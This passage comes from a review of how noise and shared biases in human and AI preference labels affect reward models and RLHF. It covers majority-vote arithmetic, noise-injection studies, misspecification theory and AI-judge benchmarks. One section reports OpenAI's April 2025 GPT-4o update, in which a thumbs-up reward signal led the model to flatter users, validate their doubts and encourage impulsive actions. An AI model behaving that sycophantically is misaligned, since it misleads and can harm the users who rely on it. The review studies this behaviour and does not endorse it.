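| Response times | Strength of preference from caution, if the drift-diffusion model holds; average utility from the vote count in a mixed anonymous group | Time spent deciding, reading and being interrupted; preferences and biases |
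| Written reasons | Different interpretations from slips and misreadings | The real causes of a choice and explanations that people made up afterwards |

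## Whether a better model of the noise gives a better AI system

A developer could spend money on more labels instead of on modelling how raters choose. A sceptic would say that more labels are usually the better buy, because random errors average out regardless of their cause.

Suppose one of two answers is clearly better, and each rater independently picks the wrong one 30% of the time. A majority of nine raters is wrong only if at least five of them are, which happens about 10% of the time:

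$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{9-k} \approx 0.10$$

The calculation is the same whether the errors came from tiredness or from fluctuations in the brain's value areas, but it assumes that each rater is right more often than not. If the worse answer has a confident tone that appeals to nearly everyone, each rater might be right only 45% of the time. A majority of nine would then be right 38% of the time, so asking nine people would be worse than asking one.

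| Number of raters | Majority is right if each rater is right 70% of the time | Majority is right if each rater is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 9 | 90% | 38% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 16% |

Developers don't need nine labels for every pair, because a reward model pools labels from similar pairs. As with repeated labels on a single pair, random errors tend to cancel out, but the model still learns any bias that raters share.

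The formula given earlier for corrected losses implies that, with a random flip rate of ε, a developer needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as with clean data, or 6.25 times as many at 30%. Cutting the flip rate from 30% to 20% would help about as much as collecting 2.25 times as many labels. So even if all errors were random, reducing them could save money, but only if it cost less than buying the extra labels.

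### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can measure the harm from noise by adding it to labels they trust. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. They trained a large reward model on human choices and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller language model, with 770 million parameters, wrote eight responses to each prompt. The researchers paired up these responses and labelled which was better in each pair, deliberately making between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They then trained the smaller model on these labels with DPO and measured how often the reward model scored its new responses higher than the starting model's.

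Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model somewhat with 45% of labels wrong, but made it slightly worse with 50% wrong.

Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise: flips at the same rate on every pair, Bradley-Terry choices with a low β, and random errors in the score of each response. At a given error rate, all three did about the same harm. This supports the sceptic, because it suggests that a developer needs to know how many labels are wrong but not why. However, in all three the better response is still more likely to win on every pair, so none imitates raters who share a bias.

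The kind of noise did affect whether cleaning the data helped. The researchers kept only pairs with a score gap large enough to imply at least an 80% chance that the better response would be chosen. This discarded more than half of the data but improved the results for Bradley-Terry noise and scoring errors, which are most common on close pairs. It didn't help with uniform flips, which are equally common on close and easy pairs. The filter had an unrealistic advantage because it used the same scores that defined the right answers. Of the simpler precautions, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model generally didn't help, and more dropout, a standard way to stop networks memorising their data, made the results significantly worse.

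Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, provide a theory of when training survives such errors. A language model represents each text internally as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. In their theory, the examples form two clusters of points, one for each correct response. If the clusters are tight and far apart, random flips barely move the boundary that the model learns between them, and it makes almost no mistakes until nearly half the labels are wrong. With looser clusters, the number of labels needed to withstand a flip rate of ε grows at least roughly in proportion to

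$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

where γ measures how tight the clusters are. Going from 20% to 40% flips multiplies this by nine, and halving γ multiplies it by four.

They tested the theory on Llama 3.1 8B with statements that do or do not express some trait, reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up longer for a trait whose two clusters were far apart in the model (a distance of 18.3) than for one whose clusters were close together (5.1). A version of Llama already trained to follow instructions separated the clusters more, and its accuracy held up better when labels were wrong. A smaller Llama model did worse on both counts. Starting with a better language model may therefore reduce the effect of noise somewhat. But every statement had a known right response, so the task was much simpler than choosing between two essays.

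Im and Li also expect their theorem to hold when some examples are more error-prone than others, with ε set to the average error rate. That is reasonable if the error rate doesn't depend on what the examples contain. But suppose a tenth of all pairs are about medicine doses, and raters get 80% of those wrong and 4% of the rest. That average is only about 12%, yet a model that can recognise questions about doses will learn the wrong answer to most of them, however many labels it gets.

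### Errors that depend on the content

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested errors of this kind on simulated robots. They had a program compare pairs of short clips of a robot moving and label the better one, then reversed 10% to 40% of the labels. They trained the robots with RIME, a method designed to resist noisy labels. RIME keeps labels that roughly match the reward model's predictions and reverses those that strongly contradict them.

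The table shows some of the robots' average returns after training, where higher is better. "Different effort" means errors were more likely when the robot's joints pushed much harder in one clip than in the other. "Model unsure" means the errors were in the pairs where the reward model was least certain, and the last column combines this uncertainty with similarity between the clips.

| Robot and share of labels reversed | Uniform errors | Different effort | Model unsure | Model unsure, clips alike |
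|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 10% | 848 | 905 | 918 | 762 |
| Walker, 30% | 363 | 625 | 498 | 369 |
| Half-cheetah, 10% | 652 | 642 | 550 | 562 |
| Half-cheetah, 30% | 473 | 440 | 182 | 295 |
| Quadruped, 10% | 575 | 568 | 460 | 326 |
| Quadruped, 30% | 313 | 216 | 195 | 156 |

With 10% of labels reversed, targeted errors did more harm than uniform ones in 20 of 24 combinations of robot and error type. The four exceptions were all on the walker, where targeted errors were often easier to handle. Li and colleagues suggest that errors tied to effort form a pattern that RIME can detect. Errors on pairs where the reward model is unsure are harder to catch because the model has no firm prediction for them to contradict. Results also varied a lot between runs. The walker's return of 363, for example, averages five runs with a standard deviation of 177, so some of the differences in the table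 could be chance.

The paper also reports that methods with no protection against noise often beat RIME. RIME failed to come first in 94% of the comparisons on the half-cheetah, 63% on the walker and 56% on the quadruped. Each comparison had four methods, so if they were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time. By that standard, RIME did badly on the half-cheetah but better than average on the other two robots.

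These experiments weaken the sceptic's case, since they show that the same share of wrong labels can do very different amounts of harm depending on which pairs are mislabelled. They are less useful for deciding between theories of human error, because the researchers chose the error patterns. In some cases they used the reward model's uncertainty to place errors where it was most vulnerable. Real raters can't see that uncertainty, although they may well hesitate over the same pairs.

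### How wrong a model of the rater can be

Every model of human choice is wrong to some extent. If small mistakes in the model led to large mistakes in the learned reward, improving the model would help little until it was almost perfect.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this for systems that infer a person's reward from their actions. They first proved that when actions can vary continuously, as with a steering angle, there could always be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the system gets badly wrong. Suppose the data contain a steering angle of 31.72°, and the driver chooses angles extremely close to 31.72° only when they are in no hurry. The range is so narrow that this habit hardly changes the driver's overall behaviour, yet it makes this one observation strong evidence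 about what they want. A system whose model leaves out the habit will miss that evidence.

Hong and colleagues regard such cases as contrived and also proved a more hopeful result. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\,[D_{\mathrm{KL}}]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's behaviour is from the model's predictions, and $c$ is a lower limit on how sharply the fit worsens as the reward moves away from its best value. Improving the model of the person then steadily lowers the limit on the error in the reward.

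The size of $c$ matters a great deal for preference labels. For a single comparison in the Bradley-Terry model, the corresponding quantity is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the choice probability. This is 0.21 at 70% and 0.01 at 99%, so the same small mistake about a rater's consistency is harmless at 70% but serious at 99%. Suppose a rater picks the better answer 0.9 percentage points more often than the model assumes. If the true score gap is 0.85, they pick it 70.9% of the time instead of 70%, and the system infers a gap of 0.89. If the true gap is 4.60, they pick it 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, and the system infers a gap of 6.91.

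The researchers tested the theory by having ten people land a simulated spacecraft. The players often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then tried to infer the goal from the imitator's behaviour under different assumptions about the pilot, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to the imitator itself. The inferred goal became more accurate as the assumed pilot became more human. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, too, wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rational behaviour mattered much more than which bias the simulated person had. For instance, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A system that assumes they can see both will conclude that the two rewards are nearly equal.

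*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies exactly which mistakes are harmless when a system has unlimited data and assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

| Mistake in the assumed model | Is the system sure to find the best behaviour? | Is it sure to rank all behaviours correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong β | Yes | Yes |
| The person departs from the formula, but the best action is still their most common one | Yes | No |
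| The best action is not their most common one | No | No |
| Wrong assumption about how much the person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes | No | No |

The first two rows support the sceptic's view. If a developer only wants the best option, a crude model of noise is good enough as long as people choose that option most often. The guarantee for a complete ranking fails much more easily. It holds even if β is wrong, but only if the true value is the same in every situation, and the experiments on gambles and tilted patterns suggest that people's consistency depends on the choice they face.

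The researchers in that paper expected a nearly correct assumption about discounting to give a nearly correct reward. Two years later, Skalse and Abate proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that this is not guaranteed. They measured error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all behaviours the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. The worst-case error is at least 0.5, however small the mistake about discounting.

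They also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. Under that measure, doubling every reward can look like a large error even though it doesn't change any rankings. Two sets of tiny rewards can also look almost identical even if they rank everything in opposite orders. The criticism is fair, and the measure they use instead avoids both problems by scaling rewards to the same overall size before comparing them.

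Both pairs of results concern people acting over time. The pair about discounting has no direct counterpart when a rater compares two finished answers. The general lesson about wrong models probably applies to raters too, because training a reward model also requires assuming some link between what people value and what they choose. A better model of the rater should help with typical errors, but no mathematical result guarantees that a nearly correct model will give a nearly correct reward.

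### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure at OpenAI gives some idea of what a shared bias can do in practice. On 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT‑4o included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably pushed the model towards agreeing. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

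OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this test relied on much the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal, so any bias in one was likely to affect the other. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the good results with users.

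This looks a lot like the right-hand column of the majority-vote table, with millions of ratings in place of 101 raters. It is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and did not isolate the effect of the ratings. Users also may not have been making an error. Someone may enjoy flattery and mean every thumbs-up, in which case the ratings accurately recorded what people liked at the time but not what was good for them.

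In response, OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, test for sycophancy before each release, and take testers' impressions more seriously. None of these changes involved a theory of how users decide. So the case is a good reason to worry about systematic errors, but it doesn't show that modelling them is the best remedy.

### How much training still relies on human choices

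The value of a better model of raters also depends on how much of an AI system's training uses their choices. OpenAI says its models first learn from ideal answers written by people or by existing models. Reinforcement learning then combines several reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles, and whether users like it. OpenAI does not say how much weight each signal gets or how much of each comes from human raters. Its training may also have changed since May 2025.

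A better noise model can improve only the signals that depend on someone's judgement. A program can check whether code passes its tests, so that signal has no rater noise. For written principles, developers often have an AI model judge which answer follows them better, but the AI's judgements are noisy too. Gao and colleagues collected published comparisons in which AI judges disagreed with the reference labels, such as experts' choices, on 15% to 41% of pairs. On MT-Bench, the one test with figures for both, AI judges disagreed with the labels on 15% to 34% of pairs and human crowdworkers on 19% to 37%. Those figures are from 2024 or earlier, and current models are much more capable.

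Newer AI judges still have trouble with some hard questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, and the final test contains 92 pairs on which one researcher had a confident, clear preference. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst agreed about 41% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

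The models were also inconsistent. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, a model's stated probability of preferring one of them changed by up to 25 percentage points. The researchers averaged over both orders, which removes this bias from the final answer, but the models with the largest swings still tended to score worst. Their inconsistency was apparently a symptom of poor judgement, which averaging did not correct.

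Another weakness was more systematic. A different model, Claude Opus 4.6, had generated each proposal in response to a question. The models acting as judges often focused on how well the proposal answered that question, even though the instructions asked them not to. When the researchers removed the question, their accuracy on pairs of proposals that answered the same question rose by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 such pairs.

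It is hard to conclude much from the low scores, because a model that guessed on all 92 pairs would often score anywhere between 40% and 60%. The task is also hard for people, since the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before any discussion or filtering. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which may not be enough to form a considered opinion.

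The study is more encouraging about improving labels without any model of noise. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores, which corrected some simple misreadings. Among judgements they were strongly confident about, agreement with others rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it, but with only 65 to 76 comparisons in each group, that rise could be chance. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. Combining discussion with filtering by confidence looks promising, but it kept fewer than a fifth of the judgements.

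AI judges also make the majority-vote calculation less useful. Nine copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their majority may be hardly better than a single copy. As with human raters, it also matters which images the judge gets wrong. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, to judge images of a pole balancing on a cart. The judge was wrong 46% of the time, yet the system still learned the task fairly well, with a return of −201. When the same share of errors was spread evenly, the return was −2,237. Most of the judge's mistakes were on images that looked almost the same, so they did little harm. In a harder football task, no version of the judge was good enough for the robot to learn to score.

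### Evidence from large and deployed models

None of the experiments behind the five views shows that a method has improved a deployed chatbot. The corrected loss and FA-DPO did well on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly when researchers had added the errors themselves. Horter and colleagues' bias scores greatly improved a 7-billion-parameter model, but the labels were artificial. Response times have helped in simulations and with simple choices, but ResponseRank's main gain on written answers came from agreement between raters. The work on unsettled preferences has mostly diagnosed problems, and Wu trained only small reward models in the choice-blindness study.

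KTO has the strongest results with large models (up to 30 billion parameters), but its advantage may have little to do with the psychology that inspired it.

Companies may use some of these methods without saying so. They do use simple versions of them. For example, Anthropic dropped its raters' weakest preferences, and NVIDIA removed its most disputed pairs. But a company's decision to clean its data isn't evidence that the cleaning helped.

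Few of these studies test whether spending the same money on ordinary labels would have done more good. For example, ResponseRank with agreement as a signal matched the standard model using 30% fewer pairs, but measuring agreement took four labels per pair, so it needed about 2.8 times as many labels in total. Response times cost almost nothing to record, so they would compare better with ordinary labels if they worked for long answers.

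A fair comparison would give two teams the same budget and the same starting model. One team would label as many questions as it could, once each, and the other would spend part of the money on repeated questions, discussion between raters or a model of their biases. The final judges would need more time than the raters had and the ability to check facts. If they shared the raters' biases, they might prefer the worse model, much as ChatGPT's users seemed to like the sycophantic update.
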